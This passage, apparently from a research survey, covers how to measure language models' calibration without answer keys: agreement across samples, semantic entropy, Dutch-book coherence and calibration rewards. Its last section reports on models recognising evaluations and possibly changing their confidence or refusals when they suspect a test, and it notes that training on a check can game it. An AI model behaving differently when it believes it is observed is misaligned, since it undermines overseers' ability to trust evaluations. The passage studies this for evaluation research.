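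The most serious limitation is that large puzzles and open problems are hard for different reasons. A logic puzzle with six houses requires the same kinds of deduction as one with three, but many more steps. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025), a language model translated logic puzzles into a form a separate solver could use. Grid size affected the results more than how difficult people found the puzzles, and some of the largest puzzles exceeded the computing budget. More computing power would help with those, but it may not help with a conjecture that requires a new concept.

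This matters for calibration because the size of a problem is visible. As with long proofs, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps, but a model with accurate estimates of its error rate and the number of steps can adjust its confidence accordingly. If the problem instead requires an idea that the model lacks, there may be no similar quantity to estimate, and a short, wrong argument can look complete.

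Researchers can plant questions that depend on a hidden idea, such as the integral whose root concealed a perfect square, but they must already have the idea themselves. They could get around this by training a model only on texts written before a particular discovery and then giving it the problem that the discovery solved. The researchers would know the answer, and the model would have to find the missing idea or recognise that it had not found it. This would be expensive, and each discovery would supply only a few questions.

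## Agreement among repeated answers to one question

Questions that researchers build come with an answer key, but they may be hard in different ways from open problems. Repeated sampling, introduced in the first section as a source of confidence, needs no key and can be used on the target questions themselves. The evaluator asks the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, then groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. Researchers call this self-consistency. The answers can differ between runs because a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes.

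The share of answers that agree depends on how much randomness the evaluator allows. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answers will be nearly identical even if they would have been split between two options at a higher temperature. Agreement scores are comparable only if the temperature stays the same.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Final answers are easy to group when they are numbers. For sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" then count as one answer. The rule can be too strict. When a model was asked when a television service had launched, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The date implies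 the year but not the reverse, so the method treated a consistent model as uncertain.

Semantic entropy summarises how the answers are spread over the groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i) \ln P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $i$. If the model doesn't reveal token probabilities, the evaluator can use the group's share of the samples. With groups of 14, 4 and 2 answers, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

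$$\text{SE} = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80.$$

Entropy is zero when all answers agree. If the six answers outside the largest group had all been different from one another, the largest share would still be 0.7, but the entropy would be 1.15. Entropy therefore reflects how the other answers are split, which the largest share does not, but it isn't a probability, so an evaluator cannot compare it directly with accuracy.

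Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for a version of P(True). The models in that comparison are now old. AUROC also measures only how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

### Choosing an answer and scoring it on separate samples

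The largest group's share tends to be too high when two answers are nearly tied, because the evaluator picks whichever answer came up more often by chance and then uses the same count as the confidence in that answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another. They call the calibration error Sem₁-ECE when they use one set for both steps and Sem₂-ECE when they use separate sets.

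Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, and the evaluator uses 20 samples to choose between them. The table shows the average confidence she would get from each method.

| True chance of each answer | Same samples | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 60% and 40% | 62.1% | 56.3% |
| 55% and 45% | 59.7% | 51.7% |

The separate samples give an unbiased estimate for whichever answer the evaluator chose. Their average falls below the leading answer's true chance because she sometimes chooses the other one. In the 60–40 case, this average is further from the true 60% than the average from the samples she used to choose. It would still lower an overconfident model's ECE, because any reduction in confidence does, so a lower Sem₂-ECE is not always a more accurate measurement.

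Wang, Xiao and colleagues say the two methods diverge on "hard" questions, meaning questions where the leading answer is barely ahead. A question to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time therefore counts as easy.

They tested five commercial models with 50 samples per question. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | Sem₁-ECE | Sem₂-ECE |
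|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence for most of the models. However, Wang, Xiao and colleagues recorded stated confidence as 100% whenever they could not read it, which may have made stated confidence look worse. Using separate samples lowered the error by less than 0.02 for every model. The remaining error, between 0.44 and 0.68, must have come almost entirely from models whose repeated answers agreed far more often than they were right. Some of this error may reflect faulty answer keys.

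Agreement also exceeded accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Claude's average agreement was 83.5%, but its accuracy was 48.2%. Its stated confidence was better calibrated there, with an expected calibration error of 0.203, compared with 0.345 for agreement across separate samples.

### When eighteen of twenty answers are wrong

Suppose a model gives the same wrong number in 18 of 20 answers, an agreement rate of 90%. The evaluator would have seen the same 20 answers if that number had been right. If she asked 2,000 times and got the number 1,800 times, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would narrow from 70–97% to 89–91%, but she still would not know whether the number is right.

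For numerical answers, a standard identity shows what is missing. If $A$ is the model's answer on a random run and $t$ is the true value, then

$$E[(A-t)^2] = (E[A]-t)^2 + \text{Var}(A).$$

The mean squared error of repeated answers to one question is their variance plus their squared bias. The variance measures the spread among the answers, and the bias is the difference between their average and the true value. Suppose the answers average 52 with a variance of 4, and the true value is 60. The mean squared error is 64 + 4 = 68, but repeated sampling reveals only the 4. More samples cannot reveal the bias because the variance doesn't depend on the true value.

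Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They say their method does not help with systematic errors, such as a misconception the model learned in training.

### Training a predictor on agreement

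Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so researchers have trained predictors to estimate agreement from a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), an early example, predicts entropy instead of a probability. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) samples repeated answers to unlabelled questions in advance and trains a small predictor on how well they agree. The paper reports that this predictor substantially outperformed other methods on five mathematics and question-answering tasks with nine reasoning models, including when the kind of question changed.

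The closely related *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* uses as few as two answers to each training question and records only whether they match. Whether two answers match is a noisy measure for a single question, but the noise averages out over many questions. If a model's token score is about 0.8 on 200 questions, and the second answer matches the first on 150 of them, the method converts a score of 0.8 into a confidence of 75%. After this calibration, the method needs only one answer to each new question.

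The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled questions, this confidence will match the average agreement rate. Whether it also matches accuracy is a separate matter. Write $s(c)$ for the average agreement among answers to which the predictor gives confidence $c$. Then

$$\left|P(\text{correct} \mid c) - c\right| \le \left|s(c) - c\right| + \left|P(\text{correct} \mid c) - s(c)\right|.$$

The proof covers only the first term on the right. If the predictor gives 90%, agreement is 89%, and accuracy is 60%, the first term is 1 point and the second is 29. Agreement tracked accuracy well on the paper's tasks, which include school word problems and trivia. That is useful for a tutoring program that faces similar questions, but an evaluator of research mathematics would need evidence that the second term is small there too.

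*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm this second term can do. The system it describes records a model's past attempts, with the stated confidence and outcome of each. For a new attempt, the system finds 50 similar past ones and calculates their success rate. It then averages this rate with a new confidence that the model states after reading some of the record.

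Zhang and colleagues replaced the true outcomes in the record with labels from other sources and tested the resulting confidence against the true answers. Labels from a separate language model that never saw the answer key were right 91.1% of the time and worked nearly as well as the true ones. The system's AUROC was 0.871, about the same as for agreement among ten samples, with a fifth of the computation. Labels based on the model's own majority answer worked much worse. On questions where the majority was wrong, they raised confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 compared with true labels.

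Treating the majority answer as correct can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose 30 of 50 similar past attempts succeeded, a rate of 60%. If 10 of the 20 failures gave the majority answer, majority labels would count them as successes and raise the rate to 80%. On question sets where the majority answer matched the answer key at least 86% of the time, AUROC fell by only 0.02, but where the majority was unreliable, it fell by 0.14 to 0.24.

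A separate judge is useful because it can catch mistakes that the model repeats, but an evaluator cannot easily confirm that it catches them on unsolved problems. If the judge has learned the same false theorem as the model, it will approve the same wrong proofs.

### Rewording, other methods and other models

An evaluator can try to expose a repeated error by changing something between runs. The easiest change is to reword the question, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension of their method. Rewording should help when a particular phrase causes the mistake. If a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 runs with the original wording but in only 9 of 20 after rewording, the original 90% was clearly too high. But if the model misremembers a theorem, it will probably do so however the question is worded. Rewording can also accidentally change the question's meaning, in which case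 the answers should differ.

Solving a question by a different method can expose more errors than repeating the same one. A model might calculate an integral with formulas and then estimate it numerically. A mistake in the algebra would not affect the numerical estimate. Suppose two methods are each right on 70% of questions, and a wrong answer from either is equally likely to be any of the same ten numbers. If their errors are independent, the methods agree on about 50% of the questions, and the answers they agree on are right 98% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, only one wrong answer is possible, so the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time.

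Now suppose both methods rely on the same false theorem in 20% of the numerical questions and produce the same wrong answer there. They err independently on the rest, and each is still right 70% of the time overall. They now agree more often, on 81% of the questions, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the answers they agree on are right only 75% of the time.

The same calculation applies to different models, which often share mistakes, as the section on unlabelled questions showed. But when Zhang and colleagues estimated one model's confidence from another model's record of the same tasks, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six question sets. Each model apparently has some failures of its own, so a second model's answers can expose some errors that the first repeats.

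Researchers could test each of these changes on questions with known answers. They would collect majority answers that the model gives in at least 18 of 20 runs, then count how often each change breaks a wrong majority and how often it breaks a right one. Suppose 80% of these majorities are right, and rewording breaks 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Then 84% of the majorities that survive rewording are right, which is only a small improvement.

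### Proofs and programs

Counting final answers cannot show whether a proof is valid, since 20 runs may all correctly conclude that a theorem is true and each give an invalid proof. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a proof has to compare the arguments.

Zhang and colleagues' results for computer programs suggest that comparing texts is a poor way to measure agreement. Exact matches between programs are rare, so they used the average textual similarity of ten programs as the agreement score. The score ranked programs fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.80, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.26 and 0.39. Correct programs can look quite different from one another, as can correct proofs.

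A better approach is to split a long text into claims. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy across these answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was true.

An evaluator could similarly ask a model to rederive each step of a proof without seeing the original argument. Disagreement would show her which steps to read first. But a proof is valid only if every step is, and agreement on single steps doesn't show how often errors occur together. If a proof has 60 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, there is a 30% chance that all 60 are right if errors are independent. That chance could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the errors overlap.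 Even if every step is correct, the proof can still fail to prove the theorem, for instance because it leaves out a case.

### What high and low agreement establish

Evaluators can use low agreement to detect overconfidence without an answer key. If a question has exactly one right answer and the most common answer appears 8 times in 20, at least 12 of the answers are wrong. A model that gave each answer 90% confidence is therefore overconfident by at least 50 percentage points on this question.

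The same reasoning applies to a whole set of target questions. Suppose the largest group contains 62% of the answers on average, and the model's average stated confidence is 88%. At most 62% of the answers can be right, so the ECE of the stated confidence is at least 0.26. This bound requires the groups to be incompatible, unlike "1998" and "1 October 1998", which can both be right.

The most common answer can be right even when agreement is low. The 8 matching answers may all be right, and on a very hard problem even an answer that appears only twice may be right. The limit applies to the accuracy of individual runs, so a model can be unreliable on each run and still be right by majority vote.

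High agreement means that another run would probably give the same answer, but it sets no lower limit on accuracy. If 18 of the 20 answers to each question match, the share of right answers could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. To turn high agreement into a probability of being right, the evaluator needs to know how often the model repeats its mistakes on such questions, which requires some checked answers. If she can get only a few expert checks, she should therefore use a good part of them on answers the model gives almost every time.

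## Logical coherence across related questions

Asking a model different questions can sometimes reveal a consistent mistake that repeating one question would miss, if the evaluator knows how the answers must be related. For example, a proof that relies on a lemma cannot be more likely to be correct than the lemma is to be true. If a model gives the proof a 90% chance of being correct and, in a separate conversation, gives the lemma an 80% chance of being true, at least one of these probabilities is wrong.

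### Consistency rules

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea into a general form. If questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ stand in a known relation $P$, their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must stand in a relation $Q$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

If the model's answers violate $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, although the rule does not show which.

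They first applied such rules to chess, where programs had long been stronger than any human who might check them. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave this rating the same or nearly the same. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
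|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% once Black played the move Leela had recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate in a random sample may be too reassuring.

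Language models of the time did much worse. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast future events and found strong violations in 11% of pairs of a question and its negation, and in 59% of tests of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Randomness was not the main cause. Repeating a question word for word produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it.

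### Dutch books

Separate consistency rules, such as those for negation and rewording, are hard to combine into one score. The standard solution is to treat probabilities as prices. If a model gives an event a 40% probability, a bettor may pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, or sell one for the same price. A Dutch book is a combination of these bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

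Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that the theorem works in both directions. If a model's probabilities allow no Dutch book, they will pass every other coherence test applied to the same set.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ the number of tickets bought (negative for tickets sold), and $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ equal to 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed profit is

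$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_i b_i \left( \mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i \right).$$

In one of their examples, a model gave a 0.4000 probability to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the adjoining range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination. She pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, she collects as much as she owes, and otherwise no ticket pays. She keeps about 0.0111 in every case.

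This profit is also a lower bound on the model's total error across the three probabilities. The true probability of the combination must equal the sum of the other two. The stated probabilities miss this by 0.0334, so their errors must add up to at least 0.0334, and at least one error must be 0.0111 or more.

The argument works for any set of events. If the true probabilities are $q_i$, the bettor's expected profit is $\sum_i b_i (q_i - p_i)$. This cannot exceed the largest gap between a true and a stated probability, because her stakes add up to at most 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit, so at least one stated probability is off by at least $\ell(p)$. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this bound is as tight as possible:

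$$\ell(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i \, |p_i - q_i|.$$

In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 from the stated one. With the proof at 90% and the lemma at 80%, the profit is 0.05, so one of the two probabilities is off by at least five percentage points.

### Incoherent but calibrated

A model can be calibrated even when some of its individual probabilities are wrong. For example, a model might give 70% to 100 statements, of which 70 are true, 30% to another 100, of which 30 are true, and 50% to the negation of every statement. Of the 200 negations, 30 + 70 = 100 are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated at all three levels. But its probabilities for each statement and its negation are incoherent, because they add up to 120% or 80% instead of 100%.

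Here the deviations cancel out. If they mostly go in one direction, the evaluator can calculate a lower limit on the ECE without an answer key. Suppose the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 120% on average over 500 pairs. The average stated probability is then 60%, but exactly half of the 1,000 statements are true, so the ECE is at least 0.10. This is one of the few results about calibration that an evaluator can establish on the target questions themselves.

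### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, with two stocks per date. Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. Excluding the impossible and certain events leaves $2^4 - 2 = 14$ questions. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked.

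The open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, so its worst error on each stock-day averaged at least 20 points. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between profit and Brier score.

That correlation is impressive, but the models differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew nothing about any particular company could apply that curve to every stock and would score about 0.205 with perfect coherence. The correlation may therefore show mainly that models with coherent probabilities also stay close to sensible base rates. Andrews and Sarkar also note that the training data for several of the newer models may have included the outcomes. A model that had memorized them would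 be both accurate and coherent, which could strengthen the correlation.

Coherence is linked to accuracy partly by simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gives 70% to a statement and 50% to its negation. Changing these to 60% and 40% lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32 if the statement is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known theorem that guarantees such an improvement, whichever statements are true, when a set of incoherent probabilities is moved to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance. The guarantee applies to the set's total error, so individual forecasts can still get worse, as the 70% forecast does here if the statement is true.

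Coherence also depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When they put all 14 to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, incoherence nearly disappeared, probably because the model could make the numbers add up. A single prompt is a weaker test than separate sessions, where each answer must fit others the model cannot see. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses both formats on forecasting questions.

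Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, and some made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as incoherent. One of the most damaging was a note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". This could have happened because the model moved its forecasts towards 70%. If it would otherwise give an event 40% and its complement 60%, and moves each a tenth of the way towards 70%, its forecasts become 43% and 61%. These add up to 104%, which allows a profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual figure. A remark about having had coffee that morning also significantly increased incoherence.

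Because the measure needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to stock returns two, five and ten years after the original dates. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, all more than three times the next-day figure. This shows that some of these forecasts are wrong, and it does so years before anyone can score them. But the minimum average error it establishes is less than one point, and the actual errors could be far larger.

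### Which checks track accuracy

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), compared ten checks. It tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from news articles. It also measures incoherence as a guaranteed profit, but under market rules that give more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. The table shows how strongly this profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

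| Check | Coherence requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | the same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | $P(A \text{ or } B)$ within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
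| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best guide on platform questions and nearly the best on news questions, perhaps because it is hard to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The negation check was useful on one set and misleading on the other, so an evaluator who relied on it alone could easily rank models in the wrong order.

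General ability explains some of the pattern. Paleka and colleagues found that a model's error rate on college-level exam questions also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly, but it was one of ten checks they tried on a limited group of forecasters.

Both studies compared coherence with the Brier score, not with calibration alone. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports mixed results for calibration itself. Asking a small Llama model to reason step by step improved both its calibration and its coherence on two-step questions. But a larger Llama model was slightly better calibrated and less coherent after further training on human preferences.

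### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities for all events are 0% or 100%, and they are coherent, so nobody can construct a Dutch book against them. A more realistic forecaster might give 90% to one range of returns and divide the other 10% among the rest. Its probabilities are also coherent, but if returns land in that range only a third of the time, it is overconfident by 57 percentage points.

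A model that assigns high probability to a false theorem can likewise assign high probabilities to its consequences. A false theorem contradicts some true statement, so in principle a wide enough set of questions would expose the error. But the evaluator has to know the deduction that connects the theorem to that statement, and finding it may be as hard as refuting the theorem.

A correlation across models does not remove this problem. Paleka and colleagues' combined correlation of 0.62 means that incoherence accounts for only about 38% of the variation in Brier scores, so a coherent model can still be a poor forecaster. Researchers can measure this correlation only on resolved questions, so applying it to forecasts for 2050 or to unread proofs again assumes that it holds for those questions too.

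Very high confidence can also hide incoherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation*, a model stated close to 100% confidence in nearly everything. A model should not be more confident about a question than about one of its steps, and this model broke that rule on only about 5% of questions, because its confidence in both was usually the same. But when it rated different answers to the same question, its confidences added up to about 600% on average, although only one answer could be right. Asking about rival answers is therefore a much stricter test for a model that is highly confident in everything.

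Checking coherence can also help identify which answers are doubtful. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer separately. The total confidence was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. They correct for this by dividing the confidence in each answer by the total whenever the total exceeds 100%. If a model gives 60% to a birth year of 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, the total is 150% and its confidence in 1980 falls to 40%.

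Combining this correction with agreement among samples lowered the ECE by an average of 0.077 on one set of factual questions and 0.092 on another, compared with the best alternative. However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin expect no such signal when the model firmly believes something false, because it would then reject the rival answers, including the right one, and the total would look normal.

### Training for coherence

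Early attempts to make models more coherent, which might also make them more accurate, had discouraging results. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, but those of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions with related questions. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other checks.

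Longer reasoning may not improve coherence either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities seven frontier models gave for an event under different conditions combined to match the overall probability they gave for it. The length of a model's reasoning was not associated with its coherence.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show how training for coherence can go wrong. He penalised a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for any profit a bettor could make from its probabilities. Incoherence between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but two of the four training runs collapsed. A model could collapse by giving everything 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. When he also rewarded accurate probabilities on facts with known answers, eight of ten runs avoided collapse and coherence still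 improved greatly. These are small models and the work of a single researcher, but one would expect such collapses when a constant 50% can satisfy the reward.

Training for accuracy seems safer, and it can improve coherence as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced guaranteed profits on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall, although the negation check got worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and revises related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one as well as its probability. According to the paper, this can improve both coherence and accuracy. Unlike the probabilities alone, the reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence.

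The correlations between coherence and accuracy come mostly from models that were not trained to pass these checks. Once developers train a model on a check, a good score on it is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Evaluators would therefore need to keep some kinds of check secret, as they do with answer keys. They should also report the spread of a model's probabilities, because a model that always answers 50%, or answers only 0% or 100%, can pass many checks even if its accuracy is poor.

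## Whether confidence changes when answers cannot be checked

A model might state its confidence differently when an answer looks checkable. If so, the transfer assumption would fail, and the model could pass every test described so far and still be badly overconfident on the target questions. There is some reason to expect this, because developers can reward good calibration only on answers they can grade.

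### A reward that needs an answer key

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $q$:

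$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model's expected reward is highest when it states $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.43 if it states 95%. The correctness term is necessary because a model rewarded for calibration alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

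The developer needs $z$ for every training question to calculate this reward. Two models that behave identically on the labelled questions earn the same reward, even if one is well calibrated on open conjectures and the other states 95% confidence on every one. Later methods still need the true answers. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, but it compares each prediction with the true answer.

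A developer could replace the missing labels with a grader's verdicts, but this would train the model to predict whether the grader will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right. Suppose 60% of the answers to some kind of question are right, and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 85% of all answers, so the model gets the highest reward by stating 85% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated to the grader's verdicts but overconfident by 25 percentage points about whether its answers are right.

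### Confidence outside the training questions

A model's behaviour on unlabelled questions depends on how its training generalises. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. On new questions of this kind, the ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the usual reward. On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 before any training. RLCR helped on unfamiliar questions too, but its error there was seven times as large as on the familiar kind. Damani and colleagues call the error outside the training domain "often high in an absolute sense".

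*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model trained with RLCR on mathematics problems, was overconfident by 23 to 52 points on three harder question sets. This is the model mentioned in the section on easy-to-hard splits. The table gives its results on the three sets, including NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. Average confidence is the accuracy plus the reported gap. The last two columns compare ordinary RLCR with RLCR from a different starting point, called CalibSFT.

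| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE, ordinary start | ECE, CalibSFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinervaMath | 52% | 75% | 23.1% | 12.0% |
| NQ-Open | 23% | 76% | 52.4% | 30.9% |
| LiveBench-Reasoning | 32% | 61% | 29.1% | 7.8% |

The paper traces the overconfidence to the numbers the model stated before RLCR began. Fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. If a model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to this value is

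$$\pi_i (u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating the value and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question but states 95% in 99 of 100 answers and 30% in the remaining one. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

CalibSFT gives the model practice at stating low confidence before RLCR starts. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training question and assign each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's label. For a question with a success rate of 40%, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for every target value.

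This reduced the ECE substantially on all three sets, but not always because confidence became more realistic. On LiveBench-Reasoning, accuracy also rose by 10.5 points, which could explain about half the improvement. Across five training methods and 16 question sets, CalibSFT lowered the ECE in 61 of 80 cases. The NQ-Open gap may also be somewhat exaggerated, because grading required an almost exact match with an accepted answer.

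These results show that training a model to be calibrated on one set of questions can leave it very overconfident on another. They do not show that checkability affects confidence. All the question sets have answer keys, and the paper counts MinervaMath as similar to the training data because it is also mathematics.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This may understate recognition, since a model can recognise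 a test without mentioning it. Both models are now old, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for frontier models.

Neither 2025 measurement covered the models' confidence in their answers. It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes models' behaviour in general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies titled "Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety" and "Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour". In a safety test, a model may refuse a harmful request because it suspects it is being tested, but even a large effect of this kind would not show that the model also changes its stated probabilities.

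Recognising a test is also different from recognising a checkable answer. A customer who asks a chatbot to add up an invoice can easily check the sum but is not testing the chatbot. An open conjecture in a benchmark is part of a test, even though nobody can check the answer. An experiment on checkability has to vary separately whether a question is part of a test and whether its answer can be checked.

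Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to a controlled comparison in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks worded either like an exam or like an ordinary request. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, with little consistent gain in accuracy. In a separate comparison, praising caution reduced the number of confidently wrong answers, while praising competence made answers shorter and riskier.

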